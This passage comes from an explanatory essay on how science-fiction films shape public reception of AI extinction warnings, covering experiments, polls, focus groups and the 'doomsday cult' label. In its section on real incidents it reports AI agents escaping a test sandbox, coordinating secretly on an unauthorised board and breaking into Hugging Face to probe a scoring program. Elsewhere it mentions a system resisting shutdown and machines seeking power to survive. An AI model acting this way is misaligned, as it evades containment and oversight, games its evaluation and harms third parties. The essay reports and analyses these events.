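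Researchers also have no unexposed group to compare viewers with because, as the interviews in Budapest showed, even people who never watch science fiction know some of its plots. Comparing viewers with non-viewers therefore measures only the effect of additional exposure, which may be small even if the first exposure in childhood had a large effect. Researchers can avoid the problem that people choose what they watch by deciding who sees which story, but they can't undo what people saw before.

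### Fiction that did change attitudes

Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, tested the effects of dystopian fiction in three experiments. Participants read passages and watched film clips from *The Hunger Games* or *Divergent*, two series in which young people rebel against an oppressive regime. Afterwards they were more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Their trust in politics and their sense that they could influence it did not change, although critics often expect the genre to make people cynical.

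In the first experiment, each series raised support for violent political action by about eight percentage points, according to Jones and Paris's summary for Good Authority. The control group, which read and watched nothing beforehand, had only 96 people, so this result alone could have been luck, but the later experiments produced similar figures. In the third, one group watched real news clips of riot police using tear gas and water cannons on protesters. According to The Critical Flame's *How Dystopian Narratives Can Incite Real-World Radicalism*, this group was no more willing to justify political violence than the control group. Those who saw *The Hunger Games* were again seven to eight points more willing than the news group.

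This fiction changed attitudes, while a list of film titles and a picture of Skynet did little. That may be because Jones and Paris exposed people to more fiction by having them follow part of a story. The story may also have fitted the question better. The heroes of *The Hunger Games* have to decide whether violence against an unjust government is right, and the audience is on their side when they do. Viewers of *The Terminator* have to work out for themselves whether a government should license AI companies or ban a weapon. The experiments can't separate these explanations, because Jones and Paris changed both the amount of fiction and the question.

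The result is relevant to AI protest because films about machines have heroic rebels too. Someone who has just watched Neo or John Connor fight the machines may feel some sympathy for people who blockade an AI company. But neither series that Jones and Paris used is about AI, and they measured approval of radical and violent action in general, whereas radical protest about AI is nonviolent. The films also make it easy to side with the rebels, because the audience has seen what the machines do by the time the rebels appear, while a protester outside an office has to convince passers-by that there is something to rebel against.

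## Does a warning that resembles a film become easier to believe or easier to dismiss?

Most people who hear a warning that AI could wipe out humanity already know a film with that plot. Many of the prominent people who give these warnings play down the similarity because they fear the warnings will be taken as film fantasy, while others think they should acknowledge the resemblance and make use of it.

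### The quarrel over *The Terminator*

In March 2021, on the podcast *The Weeds*, Matt Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked his guest, Kelsey Piper, whether the threat was real. Piper, a journalist who writes about AI risk, said it didn't look much like *The Terminator*. She thought films about robots that loathe humanity had damaged work on AI risk, because people who picture such robots find the whole idea ridiculous. In 2018 the writer and podcaster Sam Harris had called the Hollywood scenario a "cartoon fear" that nobody was really talking about. His guest, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn of an AI takeover, complained about journalists who put a Terminator on every article.

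The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, had the same trouble. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures programme, recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that at first every article about its work on AI risk had a Terminator in it. She responds to the comparison by saying that real AI systems have no malevolence or human intent. The institute sponsors contests for stories and television scripts in which AI does good, so that people have something else to picture.

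The astronomer Martin Rees made a broader version of this complaint in 2013, which *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes. He thought that so many end-of-the-world films might make it hard to persuade the public that real catastrophes could happen. Rees, Piper and Javorsky know their audiences well, but none of them measures this effect.

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who worry about AI risk, a writer using the name skluug quotes both podcast conversations and disagrees with all three speakers. The writer would have answered yes to Yglesias's question, apart from the time travel, because machines may become more powerful than people and may not share their goals. These possibilities make a good plot for the same reason that they are dangerous, so a campaigner who rejects the comparison gives up a point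 the listener already understands.

### Did the critics get the film wrong?

Piper, Harris and Yudkowsky all objected to the image of machines that hate people, but skluug points out that Skynet attacks to survive, not out of hatred. Researchers have a similar idea called instrumental convergence, which is that machines with very different goals would have similar reasons to protect themselves and gain power, because both help with almost any goal.

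Skluug is right about the script, but Piper was talking about what listeners imagine, and many may remember the machines as malicious. A campaigner could correct this in one sentence by reminding listeners why Skynet attacked, which seems easier than persuading them to forget the film.

The essay concedes that the time travel is absurd and that Skynet fights a roughly fair war, which a far more intelligent machine would not. On the second point, skluug answers that this makes the real danger "worse than Terminator". That is a fair point about how bad the outcome would be, but it doesn't correct the film's suggestion that people would have time to organise.

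How much a warning resembles a film also depends on which disaster a researcher has in mind. Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox, used two scenarios by the AI researcher Paul Christiano to argue that an AI disaster wouldn't look like *The Terminator*. In one, AI systems seek influence, which Matthews took to mean persuading people. Christiano replied that he had meant control of resources in general, including the military, and that this scenario was more like *The Terminator*. He thought Matthews had done better at describing the other scenario, which is less like the film.

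### Is it dishonest to deny the likeness?

According to an essay by skluug, campaigners often say that AI risk is different from the film because people find the film silly and campaigners don't want them to find AI risk silly too. Skluug calls this "fundamentally dishonest", since speakers should ask whether a claim is true before asking how it will sound. Skluug blames motivated reasoning and doesn't accuse anyone of deliberate deception.

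The charge fits a speaker who sees the likeness and denies it. It doesn't obviously fit Piper, Harris or Yudkowsky, who each named a difference they believed in. They were wrong about Skynet's motive, but that may have been an honest mistake. The charge is fairer against someone who says the danger is nothing like *The Terminator* and then changes the subject, because the listener may conclude that nobody expects machines to kill people.

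The same standard applies to skluug, who recommends the comparison partly because it conveys how much is at stake. That argument also relies on the comparison's effect on the audience. In the imagined reply to Yglesias, skluug says that the AI part is for real "100%", which some listeners would take as a forecast. An honest answer would have to include the differences from the film as well as the similarities.

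Denying the resemblance to *The Terminator* may not work. People find the film silly in large part because a machine exterminates humanity, and skluug notes that the warning describes the same outcome. A listener who is told the risk is nothing like the film and then hears how AI might kill everyone may wonder whether they have misunderstood or whether the speaker is hiding something. This is the hardest of skluug's points to answer, though nobody seems to have tested it.

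Bingaman and colleagues' experiment with pictures comes closest to testing this. People who saw film villains next to a warning about AI supported AI least of all. If the villains had made the warning laughable, these people should have been less worried than others who read it. Support for AI isn't the same as belief in the warning, but the result shows no sign of ridicule.

A listener can also take the comparison seriously and draw the opposite conclusion from the campaigner's. Someone who pictures an enemy with Terminators may want their own country to build them faster. Reynolds (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, collects examples from American defence officials, including Robert Work, who as deputy secretary of defence asked how the United States should respond "if our competitors go to Terminators". Reynolds adds that the image draws attention away from duller military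 uses of AI, such as analysing data to choose targets.

### What a listener can infer from the likeness

A sensible listener who has never studied AI has to judge a warning partly by how often people give such warnings when nothing is wrong. Films matter because they can inspire false warnings. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real. If it is real, the listener will hear a warning 90% of the time. If it isn't, the listener will still hear one some of the time, at a rate *f*. After hearing a warning, the listener should believe in the danger with probability

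0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × *f*).

Suppose there are 1,000 possible dangers that all look equally likely, and 50 are real. The real ones produce 45 warnings. If *f*, the share of unreal dangers that produce warnings, is 10%, the other 950 produce 95, so 45 of the 140 warnings are true, or 32%. If films have made the story so familiar that *f* is 40%, the 950 unreal dangers produce 380 warnings, and only 45 of 425 are true, or 11%.

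A listener who finds a warning less convincing because it sounds like a film is therefore reasoning well. Films can make a warning much weaker evidence even when nobody is lying. Three independent warnings at the 40% rate would raise belief to about 37%, but three people repeating a warning they all got from the same film give the listener little more evidence than one of them would.

However, 11% is still more than 5%. The warning would leave belief unchanged only if people gave it equally often whether or not there was danger, and it could lower belief only if they gave it more often when there was no danger. Someone who hears the warning, recognises it from a film and becomes more confident that AI is safe has made a mistake.

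Another mistake is to apply the 40% to every speaker. It may be about right for a stranger on the internet, but an engineer who reports that a system resisted being switched off in a test would probably have reported it even if *The Terminator* had never existed. The films also don't affect whether other engineers get the same result when they repeat the test. Once a speaker offers evidence that others can check, the listener should judge that evidence, and the likeness to a film hardly matters. If a listener's 5% was already so low because the idea sounds like science fiction, discounting the warning for the same reason would also count the films twice.

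Campaigners can also misuse the films, by treating them as evidence that AI is dangerous. At the end of the essay, skluug writes that people tell stories about AI turning on humanity because it might really happen. But screenwriters have also written about Martians destroying the Earth, and they would probably have written about murderous computers whether or not real ones were going to be dangerous, so the films' existence is not evidence either way.

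### The Seismic Foundation's message test

If resembling a film makes people dismiss warnings of extinction, these warnings should do badly against other messages about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues found that they did, in a test separate from the Seismic Foundation's survey of how important people think AI is. They surveyed 1,063 people in the United States online on 20 and 21 October 2025, using quotas for different groups, and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote.

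The researchers wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, and kept them as similar in length as they could. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. The researchers used these choices to judge what would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative. A message that respondents picked as most and least compelling equally often scored about zero.

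Of the six themes, jobs came first, children also scored highly, weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and existential risk came last. The abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme across all demographics, which is too strong. It ranked last or second to last for most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Respondents had to pick a worst message every time, so the method ranks messages and can't show that any of them failed. A person might find all four alarming and still put extinction last. The method also doesn't measure belief, since someone may think a takeover is quite possible and still be more willing to sign a petition about their child's chatbot. The researchers didn't vary whether a message resembled a film, so the low score could be due to the distance of the danger, the lack of an obvious remedy or the wording.

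Wording clearly mattered for the mental health theme too. One of its messages, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it pulled down the theme's average, which was about zero without it. Because each theme had only three messages, its rank depends heavily on how well they were written. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only a few of the many possible messages.

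They also had an interest in the result. The foundation's founder, Sander Volten, comes from a creative agency, and his Women's Forum biography, *Sander Volten*, describes using media to create urgency about AI and encourage action. Before the test, the foundation had published a report about AI's effect on jobs, children and relationships, and the paper presents the test as validating that approach. A co-author works for the campaign agency Blue State. But Trippenbach and colleagues say that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so the result can't have been entirely welcome. The test still deserves attention, though their interest is a reason to want an independent repeat.

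Longer explanations seem to have more effect, at least on belief. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

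In a pilot study by Wilson, 52% of subjects became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence. Neither this result nor the one from the Harvard audience is strong. The Harvard audience chose to attend and was already very worried, and people asked the same question twice in one evening can guess what the organisers hope to hear. But both results suggest that newcomers don't automatically dismiss the idea when someone explains it to them.

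### Do people reject warnings because they mention death?

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the poor results of extinction messages differently. They draw on terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of death defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. On this account, a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would trigger that defence, and most people would dismiss it.

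Terror management theory has done badly in replications. *Many Labs 4* (2019) repeated a classic 1994 experiment in 21 laboratories with 2,220 participants and couldn't reproduce its finding under any conditions. In *Not so terrifying after all?*, Treger, Benau and Timko (2023) pooled their own failed attempts and found an average effect no different from zero, though they couldn't rule out that online recruitment or changes in society were to blame. Chen and colleagues reviewed more than 800 studies of the theory in 2025, and Replication Index published a blog post about their review with a pessimistic title, *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025).

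Rife et al. (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, confirmed one part of the theory. Across 22 laboratories and 3,447 people in 11 countries, researchers were able to bring thoughts of death to mind, and the effect was strongest when they measured it straight away. A warning of extinction probably does make people think about dying, but it doesn't follow that they reject the warning.

Trippenbach and colleagues' own data also count against the explanation. Weapons of mass destruction kill people too, yet messages about them scored better than messages about existential risk. Internet searches about AI and suicide rose sharply after news of teenagers' deaths, while searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low. People paid attention to death when it had happened to a particular person. Their other explanation, that people respond to dangers they can relate to their own lives, fits these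 facts much better and doesn't need terror management theory.

### Nuclear war and *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC showed *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million people watched it, according to *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012). Unlike *The Terminator*, it was meant as a warning. Its makers called it a public service announcement, and its writer worked from government studies of the effects of nuclear weapons and from books by opponents of the arms race.

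Both sides expected the film to change minds. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, a halt to the build-up of nuclear weapons, obtained advance copies and organised viewing parties. Conservatives feared a public panic, and doctors cleared their schedules for the next day.

The panic didn't come, and telephone lines for distressed viewers stayed largely quiet. Some teenagers were shaken, but one child asked when the film was supposed to be scary, and a psychology professor suggested that it might have seemed mild next to *Halloween II*. In a television interview, a family that supported nuclear deterrence called the film propaganda, while a family that supported a freeze called it a slap in the face to complacent people. Overpeck notes that neither could point to a particular scene it agreed or disagreed with. This looks like assimilation, since both families fitted the film into what they already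 thought.

Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, report on random national telephone surveys conducted before and after the film on the evening of its broadcast. Views of armaments and nuclear war hardly changed. The one surprise was that President Reagan gained support, as leaders often do in a crisis. Support for the nuclear freeze didn't change either, according to a George Washington University poll that Overpeck cites. It had little room to grow, since polls in 1982 had already put it as high as eight in ten.

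In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards, and found changes beyond views on policy. The salience of nuclear war had changed substantially, and people were less confident that their own political actions could help prevent one. They rated their chances of survival lower and were less keen to survive. Even so, they were more likely to say they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

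Many of the changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the publicity around the film, though other events that tense autumn may have contributed. The two studies are compatible, since the film seems to have changed how people felt about nuclear war and what they intended to do, but not which policy they preferred.

Historians disagree about the film's effect on Reagan, who wrote that it left him greatly depressed. Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a stark reversal in his rhetoric and policy. Overpeck finds no immediate change. Reagan sped up research into missile defence and still placed new missiles in Europe. Even if Craig is right, it's hard to say how much the film contributed, because his claim covers several events.

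Trippenbach and colleagues treat *The Day After* as a success that AI campaigners can't simply copy, because atomic bombs had already destroyed two cities and many viewers remembered the Second World War. They overstate the film's success, but the difference they identify is important. Reagan said people already knew what the film showed, that nuclear war would be horrible. His opponents agreed that it would be, so the two sides could argue about what to do. The nuclear freeze campaign was also large before the film appeared. Hundreds of thousands of people marched in New York in June 1982, and the campaign's demand was short enough to fit on a placard.

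AI campaigners have had to start by arguing that the danger exists at all. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, which has given campaigners something closer to a precedent. The message outline in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) puts the break-in before any mention of catastrophe.

### Asteroids after *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*

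The asteroid films are the most encouraging precedent for skluug, who quotes the philosopher Toby Ord from the *80,000 Hours Podcast*. Ord recalls that a comet's collision with Jupiter made the news, and that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* then made "quite a splash in the public consciousness". This coincided with political support for work on asteroids, and that support stayed bipartisan. The programme has since fulfilled much of its mission.

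Ord has no measurement of the films' effect, so he can say only that they coincided with the funding. Astronomers had watched the Jupiter collision in 1994, four years before either film came out, and politicians might have paid for the work anyway. Still, his account shows that a ridiculous film needn't discredit a serious cause. In *Armageddon*, NASA sends a crew of oil drillers to blow up an asteroid with a nuclear bomb, and people still took real asteroids seriously.

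Astronomers could point to a collision that had just happened, and they could find large asteroids with telescopes and calculate where they were going, so anyone who thought their warning came from films could check it. They also asked for little, since looking for asteroids is cheap by government standards and no industry loses money when someone finds one. Campaigners who want to halt advanced AI are asking some of the world's richest companies to stop making their main product because of an argument about machines that nobody has built yet. Ord isn't optimistic that other causes can repeat the astronomers' success.

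## Have real AI incidents changed how the films are used?

In July 2026 an attack by AI agents gave campaigners who warn about AI a real event to point to, as the comet had done for astronomers. If the replacement hypothesis is right, such an event should take the films' place. The students in Budapest relied on films a little less after ChatGPT was released, but an attack is a better test of the hypothesis than a useful product.

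### The break-in and the resignation

OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, could hack computer systems. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an environment cut off from outside systems. On 11–13 July they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. At first neither company knew what the agents had done, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

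METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. The secret cooperation and loss of control would suit a film, but the apparent motive is closer to Bostrom's paperclips than to Skynet, since the agents pursued a narrow goal in a way their makers hadn't intended.

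In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that month that he left before his equity vested, so resigning probably cost him money. His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed with the warning and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he believes the warning, but it does little to show that he is right. The break-in is evidence of what AI agents can do, but it is far from showing that they could kill everyone.

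### The Engagious focus groups

Engagious, an American consultancy, used dial tests to measure how people respond to the story of the break-in. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show their reaction as they listen to a script. Engagious ran one round on 28 and 29 July and another on 13 and 20 August, with conservative and liberal men and women.

The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Participants supported the script's six policies, which included government safety tests, compulsory incident reporting and a "kill switch", whether or not they feared catastrophe.

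Engagious doesn't explain why the executives failed to persuade conservatives. Distrust may be part of the reason, since 74% of respondents to the September Quinnipiac University Poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Some listeners may also have taken talk of AI catastrophe as industry hype, meant to make the companies' products seem powerful. But neither possibility explains why liberals reacted differently.

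For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of the break-in. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect", and participants no longer saw the warnings about future catastrophe as scaremongering. Most had not heard of the incident, which Hugging Face had disclosed about a month earlier, and many reacted with horror.

In response to the story, participants also named films and series, including *2001*, *Maximum Overdrive*, *Mission: Impossible*, *I, Robot*, *The Terminator* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. Some of these are a poor match for the incident. In *Maximum Overdrive* (1986), for example, lorries and vending machines start killing people as the Earth passes through a comet's tail. Participants seem to have recognised a general pattern of machines turning on people rather than looked for the closest plot.

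Participants used the films to make sense of the incident, which counts against the idea that vivid real events simply replace films like *The Terminator* in how people talk about AI. They assimilated the incident to the films, but without dismissing the warning as film fantasy. Their reason to believe the warning was now the break-in rather than the executives, but their imagery still came from the films.

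The break-in probably caused the improvement by making catastrophe seem plausible. Personal relevance, which Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction warnings lack, doesn't seem to explain it, because the break-in had no more connection to the participants' lives than the executives' warnings did.

However, the evidence is thin. Engagious gives no group sizes or dial scores, and focus groups are usually small. It didn't assign people to the two scripts at random, and at least two weeks of news separated the rounds. It also changed other parts of the script, which may explain some of the improvement. For example, it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't think was true of themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better.

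Engagious suggests that participants may have mentioned films simply because the second script openly acknowledged the "science fiction" and "Hollywood" nature of AI risk. To separate the effect of this wording from that of the script's subject, a researcher could randomly assign people to hear about the executives or the break-in, with or without the mention of Hollywood. The script still persuaded people while comparing the danger to a film, which is some comfort to campaigners who, like skluug, want to make the comparison openly.

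It isn't clear who paid for the groups. Engagious' *Swing Voter Project* describes the company as a "message refinement consultancy" that works for large companies and government leaders, but names no client for the AI research. It calls the script in favour of regulation "pro-safety" and the other "opposition", which suggests that the client wanted regulation. Such a client would want to know which messages work, but would also be pleased to hear that a message had worked.

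### Fitting the incident into a story

Focus group participants hear about an incident in a few sentences, but people who write about one at length also use familiar plots. In late August the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a viral essay that claimed to explain the Hugging Face break-in in plain English. Wright (2026), in *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, writes that Patel told the story as the rise and fall of three bot "civilizations". Critics thought this was fanciful, and the essay revived the debate about whether AI could ever be conscious.

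Patel's story is more like the history of an ancient empire than a killer-robot film. But both kinds of story can mislead people about motives, because readers expect empires to want power and killer robots to want people dead. Someone who understands the break-in through either kind of story may never learn that the agents seem to have been after a scoring program.

Journalists also compare AI risks to fiction. In October, three months after the break-in, the Los Angeles Times described the risk of AI escaping human control as "once the stuff of science fiction". The same article quoted Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who brought up *The Terminator*. He didn't mention Hugging Face in the quoted remarks.

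### An evening at Harvard

The Harvard survey took place on 11 March 2026, four months before the break-in, so it shows the effect an argument can have without an incident. Nate Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised objections for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Soares and Kestin asked attendees for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if companies developed the technology "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 answered both before and after the event.

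The 15 newcomers all raised their estimates or kept them, and the ten self-described experts all lowered theirs or kept them, but these groups are small. Only two experts lowered their estimate, which is too few to show that experts found the case less convincing. The rise in the median from 50% to 70% looks larger than it was, because people chose between seven broad ranges and the median moved up by one. The average rose by about six points, and 61% of the 89 people didn't change their answer.

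Self-selection mainly limits how far the result applies to other people. Before the talk, the audience's median estimate was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, and 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a national poll that year. Conservatives unmoved by Musk's warning probably would not have come.

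Self-selection can't easily explain why people changed their minds during the evening, because Kestin and Soares compared each person's later answers with their earlier ones. But 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unimpressed.

The contrast between newcomers and experts has another weakness. Kestin and Soares waited until after the event to ask people how much they had already known about the arguments. Someone impressed by the talk might have decided they had known very little, and someone unmoved might have decided they had heard it all before. This could produce some of the pattern even if prior knowledge made no difference.

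Before the talk, newcomers gave estimates about as high as those of people who knew the arguments well. Their pessimism must have come from something other than detailed arguments, perhaps news or films, but the survey didn't ask about its source.

### Polls in the autumn of 2026

Public First polled 2,064 US adults for Politico on 13–15 September about the risk that AI would destroy humanity. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought this outcome almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. On the left, 72% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 61% on the right.

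It's hard to know how much of this concern is new. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June, before the break-in. In it, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% of all respondents put AI among their top two issues, and Jain's figures imply that about 7% of those who thought extinction likely did.

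Public First's 37% who saw at least a significant risk doesn't necessarily show an increase on Jain's 27%, because a person can see a significant risk of something and still think it unlikely. Wording could also explain much of the difference between Quinnipiac's 73% and an earlier YouGov result. YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac asked in September about future AI systems that "could potentially threaten human survival", which is much easier to agree with.

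Repeating the same question is a better way to measure change, and polls that did so found little change. In September, 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August, The Straits Times reports. A three-point rise between samples of this size could easily be chance.

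Pew Research Center (2026) has the longest series of polls. It asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, in the months after ChatGPT's release, and was still 52% in June 2026. The latest poll came before the break-in, and none of the repeated questions is about extinction, so the results don't rule out a rise in fear of it.

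Even a clear rise in September would be hard to attribute to the Hugging Face incident. Coxon had just resigned, and Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) came out the day before Public First began its poll. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

Support for slowing AI also doesn't prove that people believe in catastrophe. In the same poll, 55% said a slowdown would be a good thing. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that by late October more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But the participants in Engagious' first round supported regulation whether or not they feared catastrophe, and voters may want a slowdown to protect their jobs.

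No pollster seems to have asked whether people find an AI catastrophe realistic or more like science fiction. Public First's question comes closest, since people who see a significant risk don't consider the danger pure fantasy, though they may still picture it as *The Terminator*.

### Why some people are still unmoved

In a November essay, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes asking at a book talk by the technology critic Paris Marx why activists who fear extinction and protesters against data centres have so little in common. The audience laughed. Marx has called the apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that promotes AI companies' products and plays down more ordinary harms, a view that combines the film-fantasy and industry-hype readings. The audience at a left-wing critic's book talk is no more representative than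 the one at Harvard, but the laughter shows that the incidents had not persuaded everyone.

Wennerberg accepts that the researchers are sincere but thinks their calm manner makes them hard to believe. Hubinger, for example, reported the possible end of humanity as if it were a "fun little factoid" while working for a company that builds the technology. This objection applies less to Coxon, who gave up his job.

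Wennerberg also suspects that some people who warn of an apocalypse enjoy the idea, because it is exciting to imagine oneself as "a kind of John Connor fighting an evil machine army". This use of *The Terminator* is about the people giving the warning rather than the danger. More incidents like the one at Hugging Face wouldn't disprove the suspicion, because people can enjoy imagining themselves as heroes even when the danger is real.

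## Why are people who warn of AI extinction called a doomsday cult?

Wennerberg suspects that some people enjoy warning of an apocalypse. Other critics often go further and call the people who warn of AI extinction a doomsday cult. People learned their idea of a doomsday cult from religious history, news reports about sects and cartoons of a bearded man with a placard, and it has little to do with robots.

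### What people expect of a doomsday sect

A movement is millenarian if its members expect an imminent, total transformation or end of the present world. In the popular picture of such a movement, a leader reveals the date to a small group, and only they will be saved. The members give up their jobs and savings and try to convert others while there is time. When the day passes, they find an excuse and believe more firmly.

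The last part of this picture comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They joined the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials were sending her messages. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue believers the day before. Charles Laughead, a doctor, lost his job for promoting her teachings. He told some visiting teenagers that only 144,000 people would be saved, and pointed out how select a group that was.

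Neither the saucers nor the flood came. Early on the 21st, Martin announced that the flood had been cancelled because her group had spread so much light. Festinger and his colleagues reported that the members kept their belief and began seeking converts, though they had avoided publicity before. The researchers explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that events contradict. They argued that this discomfort is easier to bear if other people come to share the belief.

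Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, has since read the researchers' recently unsealed notes. According to Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, the group had been seeking converts for months before the date. Laughead had published letters about the messages in a magazine, and Martin had tried to win over high-school students. After the date, Martin recanted and the group soon broke up. Riecken had also influenced the events he was supposed to observe. The members revered him as "Brother Henry", and Martin wrote her message about the light only after he had come back into the house and declared that his doubts were gone.

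Researchers who studied other groups mostly did not find what Festinger found. Failed predictions shrank a Baha'i group and damaged recruitment among Jehovah's Witnesses, for example. Two influential reviews nevertheless concluded that religious groups often survive a failed prophecy. Kelly replies that sects which survive are easier to find and study than sects which fall apart. Of the five survivors cited in one review, he says, two collapsed at once, a third lost many members and nobody can verify what happened to a fourth. Kelly's paper is recent, and not everyone thinks it completely overturns the original study, according to the journalist Ryan Whalen (quoted on the blog SocraticGadfly, 2025). But the best-known claim about doomsday sects, that their members grow more certain when they are proved wrong, now looks doubtful.

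People who warn about AI fit parts of the schema well. Some think extinction could come within a decade, and many reached that view in a small community long before the public had heard of it. Some have made sacrifices for it, as Coxon probably did when he resigned from Anthropic. Their beliefs also include a possible paradise, since Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most influential of them, has argued that a superintelligent machine would create a permanent utopia if researchers gave it exactly the right goals on the first attempt.

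Other parts of the comparison fit badly. Martin's followers expected to be rescued, but people who fear AI extinction expect they would die with everyone else. Martin also claimed to know the day of the disaster, while most people who warn about AI speak of probabilities and think governments could prevent extinction.

### How the label reached AI

Scholars compared ideas about AI to religion well before the current warnings, and often these were the ideas of optimists. In his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci examined writers on robotics who promised an escape from the human body into a better world. *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot's (2026) essay for the Social Science Research Council, describes the same hope in the books of the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who expect technology to repair a broken world and free the mind from the dying body.

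In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote a long blog post calling people who raised the alarm about AI a "cult". He said the cult had attracted wealthy donors and some real experts, as Silicon Republic's *A16z's Marc Andreessen speaks out against AI doomer cults* (2023) reports. This makes the charge hard to answer, because an expert who agrees with the warning can be dismissed as another convert. The Daily Beast column *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) referred to "secular doomsday preachers".

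The political scientist Henry Farrell soon placed Andreessen in a cult too. In an article for *The Economist*, republished on his own site, he described two rival sects, one that worships progress and one that is terrified of godlike machines (Farrell, in *The Singularity is Nigh!*). He called both accidental by-products of science fiction and traced them to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist who predicted in 1993 that people would soon create superhuman intelligence. Farrell's main evidence against the optimists was Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which contains the words "we believe" 113 times and a list of "patron saints".

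The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 for a bundle of futurist movements that includes transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, Torres calls the bundle a secular religion and describes the dispute between its pessimists and its "accelerationists", who want AI built as fast as possible, as a family quarrel. Torres says both sides hope to colonise space and overcome death, but disagree about when it is safe to build the AI. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, finds this account polemical and says it leaves out much of the history of AI. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, objects to being grouped with Andreessen, who expects AI to matter about as much as the internet did, whereas many of Brennan's friends expect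 it either to kill everyone or to make people immortal.

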